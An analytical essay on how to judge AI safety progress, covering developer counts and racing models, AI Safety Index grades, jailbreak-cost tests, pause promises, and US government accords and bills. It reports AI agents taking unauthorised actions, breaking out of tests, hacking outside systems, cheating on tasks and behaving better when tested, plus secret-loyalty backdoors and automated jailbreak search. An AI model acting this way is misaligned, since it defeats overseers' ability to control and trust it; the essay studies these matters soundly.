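Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which Western countries combine all their most advanced AI work. A single project would have more resources than any company has today, closer ties to the American government, and no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems to everyone else. A small group that controlled it could seize power more easily, perhaps permanently.

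Outsiders would also be less able to notice problems. Rival companies have experts who understand the technology and a motive to expose each other's failings. Without rivals, someone inside the project could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but really served that person.

A single project could also be a single point of failure. It would have fewer systems to defend, and the government could help protect them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier and try harder. If they succeeded, they would have the best AI in the West. And if the project relied on a mistaken alignment method, no other Western developer would be trying a different one.

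The benefits of a single project may also be smaller than they look. Regulation could restrain a race between several companies, and companies sometimes compete to appear safer than each other. Pooling America's chips might lengthen its lead over China and give it more time to be careful, but China might respond by pooling its own. Forethought concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very unsure.

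These arguments are strongest against going from two companies to one, which is also the step with the largest benefit in the racing models. They are much weaker against going from nine to five, since five companies can still watch each other. They also give governments a reason to try binding every company to the same rules before merging companies, because in Gan's model a common rule removes nearly all of the racing with three companies still in business.

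### Whether fewer is safer

Having fewer companies probably reduces the pressure to race, as long as being first brings a large prize and companies can see how close their rivals are. Both conditions seem to hold today. But the evidence is almost entirely theoretical, and Polborn's two models give different results for more than two companies. The claim also covers only racing, so it doesn't show that fewer companies would lead to a better final outcome.

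The number of companies is even less useful for judging a particular decision, because the effect on safety depends on which company joins or leaves. According to UChicago Harris, a cautious government project could make the race safer despite adding a competitor.

Suppose that three companies are equally likely to build transformative AI first, and that each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A fourth company joins with an equal chance of being first and only an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 17 per cent:

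(3 × 20 + 8) / 4 = 17

But if the new competitor makes the other three hurry, and their risk rises to 28 per cent each, the overall risk goes up to 23 per cent. The founders would have made the world safer only if they raised each rival's risk by less than 4 percentage points. The number of companies goes from three to four either way, so counting them doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell.

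## How safety-conscious the frontier developers are

Whether a new company makes the AI race safer depends largely on how careful it is. Nobody can directly measure a company's chance of causing a catastrophe, so people look for signs of safety-consciousness in its leaders' beliefs, its promises, its actions, and the behavior of its AI models.

### Beliefs, promises, conduct and models

A company may do little to prevent a catastrophe even if its chief executive fears one. In late 2025 the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support, as Cumming reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). By the following summer, Z.ai had still not published a *safety framework*, a document setting out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. Reviewers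 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Z.ai's reliance on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI.

Companies' conduct also differs from their promises. The same reviewers consider Meta's policy for protecting whistleblowers reasonable, but Meta has also enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. OpenAI has outside experts test its models, but they finished only after its staff had been using the models widely for some time. Those tests would come too late if a model were dangerous enough to cause harm inside the company.

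A company's models can also do well on safety tests even if it has made few safety promises. Alibaba Cloud has not published a safety framework, but its models did better on standard safety tests than the reviewers expected. It got a C- for current harms, while Meta, which has published a framework, got a D-.

A model's refusals, a company's promises and its leaders' beliefs are relevant to different dangers. A model that refuses to help build a weapon reduces the risk of misuse today, but its refusals don't show whether the company would halt a training run that was going wrong. A promise to halt helps only if the company keeps it when halting is expensive. Leaders' beliefs may matter most in an emergency that no policy covers, although outsiders can only guess at them from what the leaders say.

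### The 2026 AI Safety Index

For the index, seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies in July 2026. They looked at 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Their evidence came from public documents up to 3 June and a 35-question survey that the institute sent to the companies.

Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some graded only certain domains. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. The table also includes scores from the two 2025 editions.

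| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | No |
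| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | F | No |

Existential safety is the domain closest to the final outcome. It covers a company's plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its internal monitoring of its models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers thought even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, but gave them better grades than the rest because they had done more research and helped more outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

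This domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score. A company that went from an F to a B for information sharing would gain half a point overall, which is more than the gap between Meta and Z.ai, even if it was no better prepared for a catastrophe. Openness helps outsiders spot mistakes, but someone who mainly cares about catastrophe should probably look at the existential safety grades before the overall ones.

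The five companies that answered the survey also ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but companies that don't answer also give the reviewers less to credit, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute accepts that it can't easily tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. It also has little evidence on how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

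Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned about catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers are very worried about advanced AI. This might lower every company's grade without changing the order much. Mistral argued that the index penalises companies for releasing *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Such a penalty would affect the order and may explain part of Mistral's low score. But the reviewers also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI, which has nothing to do with how it releases its models.

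### Comparing the editions

The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies on 42 indicators. According to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. All of these except xAI had better grades by 2026. But the reviewers in 2024 also considered things like the companies' carbon emissions, which are not among the 2026 indicators, so a company could have gained or lost marks without changing how it handled dangerous AI.

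The more recent editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are easier to compare. The same eight companies averaged 1.56 in the winter 2025 edition and 1.39 in the summer 2026 edition. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, which accounts for about four fifths of the net decline. Meta gained 0.22.

Some of xAI's decline may be because it didn't answer the survey in 2026, though it had in the past. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, which counts towards governance. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F, and its information sharing grade from a C to a D. xAI may also have become less careful, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

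The institute also added two indicators in 2026, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. One new reviewer can noticeably change the scores. If a panel of seven graded every domain and replaced one member with someone who marked a full grade lower throughout, every company's score would fall by 0.14, close to the actual drop in the average of about 0.16. A stricter marker couldn't explain why Meta rose while DeepSeek fell, but outsiders can't check how much the panel change mattered because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

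Letter grades can make very small changes look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C on the institute's scorecard because its score fell by 0.03. Crediting a campaign or a new law with improving a company's safety should require a much larger change, preferably in the domain the campaign or law was meant to affect.

### Testing the models directly

Researchers can try to make a company's models misbehave instead of reading its policies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI did this with four leading models. FAR.AI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which are reusable tricks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. Its software combined known tricks into a vast range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an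 attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak this way.

FAR.AI needed $58 to find a jailbreak that worked in every area on xAI's Grok 4.5, and $24 to find one for hacking alone. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. A skilled attacker could find many more jailbreaks for some of the models, so even Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not be secure.

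Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a wider test in December. It combines four public sets of tests with one by the company, which checks whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the score also rewards answering harmless requests on the same subjects, but gives refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without extra safety filters. An open-weight model may therefore score lower than it would in a product that added them.

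FAR.AI's ranking agrees with the AI Safety Index on the four companies it covers, with Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above xAI. Two unrelated rankings would agree this well only one time in twelve. The gaps differ greatly in size, however. Google was 0.27 points behind OpenAI in the index, but its model was at least 46 times cheaper to break than OpenAI's. A company can have good paperwork and research and still have a weakness that anyone with a few hundred dollars could exploit.

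OpenAI was still ahead of Google in late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models behave very differently from one another when they act on their own, and that open-weight models do worst.

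Agreement between tests of this kind is weaker evidence than it appears. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. If two rankings both mainly measure strictness, the second adds little to the first. The AI Safety Index also uses safety benchmarks for part of its score. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

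FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test whether models help people do harm, and don't test whether a model would act against its developer's wishes. A Gray Swan test comes closer to this problem by measuring how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The two Gemini models come from the same company, and Gray Swan published its reports on them within a week of each other. A company's next model may therefore behave quite differently from the one tested.

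### Promises to pause

Before 2026, several companies had promised to stop development if their models came too close to certain danger thresholds. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

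It can make sense for a careful company to consider its rivals before pausing, since a reckless one might overtake it. But a promise to pause that depends on rivals may never take effect. For example, three companies that each promise to pause if the other two do can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first or said what would start or end a pause.

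That summer, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier AI if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

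The letter is good evidence that worry about the speed of AI is common inside these companies, including among their leaders. It is weaker evidence of what the companies would give up to slow down, because each would lose much less under a rule that binds every company than by pausing alone.

Both companies also paused some training that summer. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security standards before returning to its old job. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the time it announced the pause, but some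 of the riskiest tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

These pauses slowed the companies down in a close race, and Anthropic paused even though it had already weakened its promise to do so. So a company can weaken its written commitments and still stop some work when it sees a problem. The AI Safety Index doesn't reflect any of this, because its evidence ends in early June.

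How much the pauses reveal depends on whether a less careful company would have done the same. Suppose that after a public failure, a careful company would pause some training 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent of the time, because it also wants to protect its reputation. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise the probability that it is careful only to 60 per cent:

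0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

A pause before anything has gone wrong would be much stronger evidence that a company is careful than a pause afterwards. If a careful company would pause this early 40 per cent of the time and a careless one 5 per cent of the time, the probability that the company is careful would rise from 50 to 89 per cent. Anthropic's training delay in November is closer to this kind of pause, since the company had not yet trained the model it wanted to make safer.

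Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also thought the companies had not used the time to put serious preventative controls in place. OpenAI had introduced monitoring that can pause a model automatically if staff don't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic had built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test. These measures would probably help with a repeat of the summer's failures, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a more capable model that had learned to avoid the monitor.

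### The leader, the average or the weakest company

To judge whether the industry as a whole has become more careful, we have to combine the companies' scores. The simplest options are to use the safest company's score, the average, or the least safe company's score. Seven companies appear in all of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, including the summer 2025 edition.

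| Score among the same seven companies | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (Anthropic) | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Weakest (DeepSeek) | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the leader's score hardly changed, the average fell by about a tenth, and the weakest company's score fell by more than half. Including all nine companies from the latest edition lowers the average to 1.27 and the weakest score to 0.33, mainly because Mistral joined the index.

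The highest safety score would be a good guide to the final outcome if the company that earned it built transformative AI first and could then protect the world from AI built by others. Even if another company got there first, the score could matter if other companies copied the leader's safety practices, which is the hope behind a "race to the top". But companies can also copy bad practices. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

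The average is probably the wrong measure, because the companies don't seem equally likely to build transformative AI first, and an extra point doesn't seem to reduce the risk by the same amount every time. Mistral probably has a much smaller chance of being first than OpenAI, so it makes more sense to weight each company's score by its chance. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a 30 per cent chance and the other six companies shared the remaining 10 per cent equally, the weighted average would be 2.16 instead of 1.27. A change in Google DeepMind's score would then affect the average far more than the same change in Mistral's.

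If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least careful company matters most. FAR.AI makes this argument about misuse. An attacker can try another model when one refuses, so the industry's safety depends heavily on the least secure models that attackers can reach. Making Claude harder to jailbreak does little to stop someone who can use Grok for $58.

Accidents are different because nobody picks the weakest company on purpose. If each company has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, pᵢ, the overall probability is

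$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Suppose that eight companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a ninth has a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is 26 per cent, and most of it comes from the ninth company. Halving the risk at all eight careful companies would reduce the total to 23 per cent, while halving it at the reckless one would reduce the total to 17 per cent.

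A careless company can do serious damage only if its models are capable enough. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that only careful companies have today could reach less careful ones within about half a year.

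Open-weight models create another problem for the weakest-company score. The security company F5 points out in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* that developers can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, but not an open one. A company that improves its safety practices will therefore get a better score in the next edition even though people still use the open model it released earlier.

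The choice of measure can change how we judge a decision. Suppose one campaigner persuades Anthropic to improve its score by 0.34 and another persuades Mistral to do the same. Either improvement raises the average by 0.04. Anthropic's also raises the highest score, while Mistral's raises the lowest, though only by 0.14 because DeepSeek then takes last place. If the main danger is that the first superhuman AI escapes its developer's control, persuading Anthropic probably did more good, as long as Anthropic is more likely than Mistral to build it. If the main danger is that terrorists use whichever model will help them, persuading Mistral may have done more, but only if Mistral's models are capable enough to be useful to terrorists and the improvement makes them harder to misuse.

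## How much attention governments pay

Campaigners can ask a government to set rules for all AI companies instead of persuading each company separately, and many people in AI safety have tried to make officials take advanced AI seriously. In 2026 the American government got companies to hold back new models, signed a safety accord with six of them and created a task force on what it now calls "super intelligence". The government also wants America to build it first, so drawing officials' attention to AI may have done harm as well as good.

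### From speeches to enforced limits

Government attention can range from a line in a speech to an order that stops a training run. This table lists the steps roughly from easiest to hardest for a government to take.

| Step | What anyone can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions and hearings | Speeches, hearings, bills introduced | Whether officials want to restrain AI or speed it up |
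| Institutes and task forces | Staff, budget, models tested | Whether anyone acts on the findings |
| Voluntary accords | Companies that sign, promises kept on time | What the companies would have done anyway |
| Binding rules | Laws in force, companies covered, fines | Whether the rules demand more than companies already do |
| Enforced limits | Models delayed or blocked, caps on development | Whether the danger fell or just moved elsewhere |

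The lowest step is the easiest to count, but the totals combine bills with opposite aims. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills passed committee in Congress, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members had introduced dozens of bills in all, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

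Counting only enacted measures doesn't solve this problem, because the count can include a plan to race and leave out an order on safety. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), a plan for American dominance in AI, as enacted. It lists President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI as defunct.

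### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

American states have passed binding rules. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the watchdog Midas Project argued in 2026 that the developer of Grok 4.5 may have broken this law by releasing the model without a report. If California ignores a clear breach, the law will do much less than its binding status suggests. Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers.

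Donald Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI, but in June 2026 he issued two directives that were more cautious, as Klare (2026) describes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. One was an executive order that let the federal government examine powerful models before their release if companies agreed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies complained that the framework for these reviews was still secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what officials were looking for or what they would do if they found it.

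Around the same time, the government intervened in particular releases. It told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was worried about the models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic later released them again. The government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government.

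These interventions are hard to place on the ladder because the government delayed releases without first creating a binding rule. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for a new model, but the companies complied anyway. The delay may have been useful. In pre-release testing, Britain's AI Security Institute took only hours to find tricks that reliably got GPT-5.6 to help with hacking, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public could use the model. But, as with ChatGPT, a later release needn't slow research.

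The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
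3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, though according to its text, laws might make sense later.

The administration soon became stricter about incidents. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that companies had to report and fix such incidents, but named no penalty for refusing (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence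 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

In December the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so although outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies hired them, it may take much longer to learn whether they found anything.

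After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In an earlier speech, Xi had called for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. This is encouraging, but the talks belong near the bottom of the ladder until the two governments agree on terms that each can check.

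### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | Control over releases | Control over the pace of development |
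|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could block them | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

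The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, so it would do more than the other two bills to prevent a developer from using an unreleased model to automate its own research. Officials could begin issuing emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the act's other powers would take 18 months to begin.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from June, when two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which had support from both parties and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have set uniform national standards.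 Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revised version. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, is now the only one of the three bills with formal backing from both parties. The bills have become stronger, but Congress is not necessarily more likely to pass one.

### Can the accord work if it leaves speed alone?

In the model of takeoff described earlier, Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety but lets each company choose its own speed. A company that moves faster still improves its chance of coming first. Making the accord's four layers compulsory wouldn't change this.

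The audits could still reduce danger if they got companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that each of three companies uses for safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share spent on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

Companies respond to the extra safety by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. If researchers learn 25 per cent faster, the probability of catastrophe falls to 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the companies kept to their old pace. With 25 per cent of computing power used for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent.

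A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't do nearly as well as a common rule. If just one of the three companies kept such a promise, its rivals would slow down a little, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, viewed the accord much more favourably, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation support each other because safety earns trust. If customers or investors punish unsafe companies, a company might gain from a good audit, and competition would then encourage some safety work, an effect Gan's model leaves out. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so customers may never learn which company did badly.

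Supporters of the accord can also cite Gan's numbers. Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent would be an enormous achievement, even without slowing anyone down. But the accord doesn't require any company to spend five times as much on safety, or any particular amount. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide how broad their own oversight should be.

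An auditor might also reduce danger in a way that the model doesn't measure. If an auditor discovers that an AI is hacking outside systems and the company stops using it, the world is safer even though nobody has done more safety research or slowed down. Auditors hired under the accord could also make a future rule on speed easier to enforce, because such a rule would need people who can check how companies use their computing power. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start", which seems about right if stronger rules follow.

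The accord would be a mistake if it made stronger rules less likely. Two weeks before it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned the Senate that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding federal standards. Members of Congress have introduced stronger bills since the accord, so it doesn't appear to have ended their interest in regulation. But they might have gone further without it, and a president who thinks companies can police themselves may be less inclined to sign a bill they pass.

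Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a weak law could do more damage than a weak promise, because Congress may not return to the subject for years. He was writing about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, a campaigner who helped to pass that draft would have moved the government to binding rules but left it less able to prevent a catastrophe.

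### How attention can feed a race

A government that believes AI will be very powerful has a reason to want it first. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government said that the country was in a race for "global dominance" and made 103 recommendations, many of them about innovation and infrastructure, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Even Trump's more cautious directives of June 2026 aimed to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. He created the Super Intelligence Force, which now supervises the safety accord, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

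Governments can speed up an AI race by paying for data centres, making it easier to build power plants or buying AI for the armed forces. Military use is particularly hard to reverse. Once a country relies on AI for its defence, its officials have a reason to oppose any pause that might leave it with weaker systems than its rivals. A rival that sees this may do the same.

Government attention can also change who controls the technology. A safety campaigner may want officials to get early access to powerful models so that they can look for dangers, but the officials can also find uses for the models that they would prefer to keep secret.

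### Is partial awareness the most dangerous kind?

One researcher who studies how governments might slow AI has argued that as governments become more aware of superintelligence, safety first falls and then rises. When awareness is low, officials may still restrict AI because voters are worried about jobs, fraud or their children, and a few concerned officials may set up something useful. The researcher gives Britain's AI Security Institute as an example.

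As officials become more aware, they realise that AI could give one country a decisive advantage over the rest. They then see the main threat as China gaining that advantage first, and treat safety rules as a handicap. In the final stage, they understand that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it, and become willing to accept strict limits. On this view, governments are most dangerous when they understand how powerful AI could be but not how hard it would be to control.

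The middle stage has precedents. After the Second World War, America proposed international control of nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan. America and the Soviet Union both knew how destructive the weapons were but didn't trust each other enough to agree, and an arms race followed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that superintelligence could be catastrophic but still wants America to build it quickly to stay ahead of China.

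If the valley exists, a campaign to raise awareness is a gamble. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent when a government pays little attention, 30 per cent when it is partly aware and 10 per cent when it fully understands the danger. A campaign wakes up an inattentive government and has a probability p of getting it all the way to full understanding. Otherwise the government gets stuck halfway. The campaign breaks even when

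10p + 30(1 − p) = 20

which gives p = 0.5. If the campaign is less likely than that to get the government across the valley, it makes the world more dangerous on average, although it would look successful by almost any measure of attention.

Some people think governments can avoid the valley because concern for national security is itself a reason to slow down. If a superintelligence might escape its makers, or if a rival would attack data centres to stop one from being built, racing would make a country less safe. For similar reasons, America and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The researcher who described the valley has made a similar argument but considers it fragile. A government might still race if it thought its own data centres were well protected, or suspected that China had some it couldn't find.

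A coalition of people who fear for their jobs or their children might also win strict AI rules without convincing any official that superintelligence is possible. But such rules may cover only the AI products people use, leaving companies free to build much more powerful systems in private.

A more basic objection, which the researcher admits, is that awareness isn't one quantity. An official can learn in any order that AI is powerful, that it could escape control and that China is close behind. The most important factor is probably whether the official sees the AI or the rival country as the main threat. Campaigners can influence this, for example by emphasising accidents at American companies instead of warning that China is catching up.

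The events of 2026 don't fit a simple valley very well. The American government moved towards both racing and caution at once, often through the same people. Many of the incidents that alarmed it involved models that broke into other systems without anyone telling them to, which makes it harder to blame a foreign enemy. But the government did not limit how fast companies could develop AI, which it might have done if it had reached the final stage.

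### What specialists in AI governance have said

People who work on AI governance have long disagreed about what governments should do. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing *intermediate goals* with experienced colleagues. An intermediate goal, such as a new law or a better-informed ministry, is more specific than "prevent a catastrophe" but broader than a single project. He reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue", and perhaps less than a few years before. His colleagues also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer.

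Open Philanthropy still funded work toward a few goals that it thought were clearly good, including some kinds of alignment research and efforts to explain how hard it is to be sure that a powerful AI system is safe. It also paid for scholarships and training, which could be useful whatever goals people later chose.

A policy researcher replied that good goals were fairly easy to find. One was to make sure the people in charge would be well equipped to make decisions in a crisis. That led to specific policies, such as making clear who is responsible when armed forces buy AI. The researcher doubted that many specialists would object, and thought the problem was that hardly anyone had tried to work out such goals.

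Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already agree. There was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI, though some of the doubters thought it would make little difference rather than do harm. The policy researcher added that knowledge wasn't enough, because officials also need good incentives and the freedom to act. This correction is helpful because a well-informed official whose job is to beat China may use that knowledge to race more effectively.

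Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey to find out more. Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, what overall plan they favoured for surviving the arrival of transformative AI, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Rethink Priorities shares its summary of the answers only on request, so the public page doesn't show which goals specialists considered harmful. The respondents also came from a fairly small community concerned with the long-term future, so even a strong consensus among them could have been a shared mistake.

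Both the survey and Muehlhauser's statement predate ChatGPT's main effects on politics. Specialists may agree more now that there are bills to compare. But in 2021 they disagreed about whether slower progress is safer, and that question still affects how we should judge a bill that limits the pace of AI.

### Which steps say something about the sign

A step is weak evidence that attention has done good if a government that only wanted to win the race would have taken it too. Such a government would hold hearings, give speeches about the power of AI and create a well-funded task force, so the lowest two steps are almost useless as evidence. An institute becomes better evidence if it finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it.

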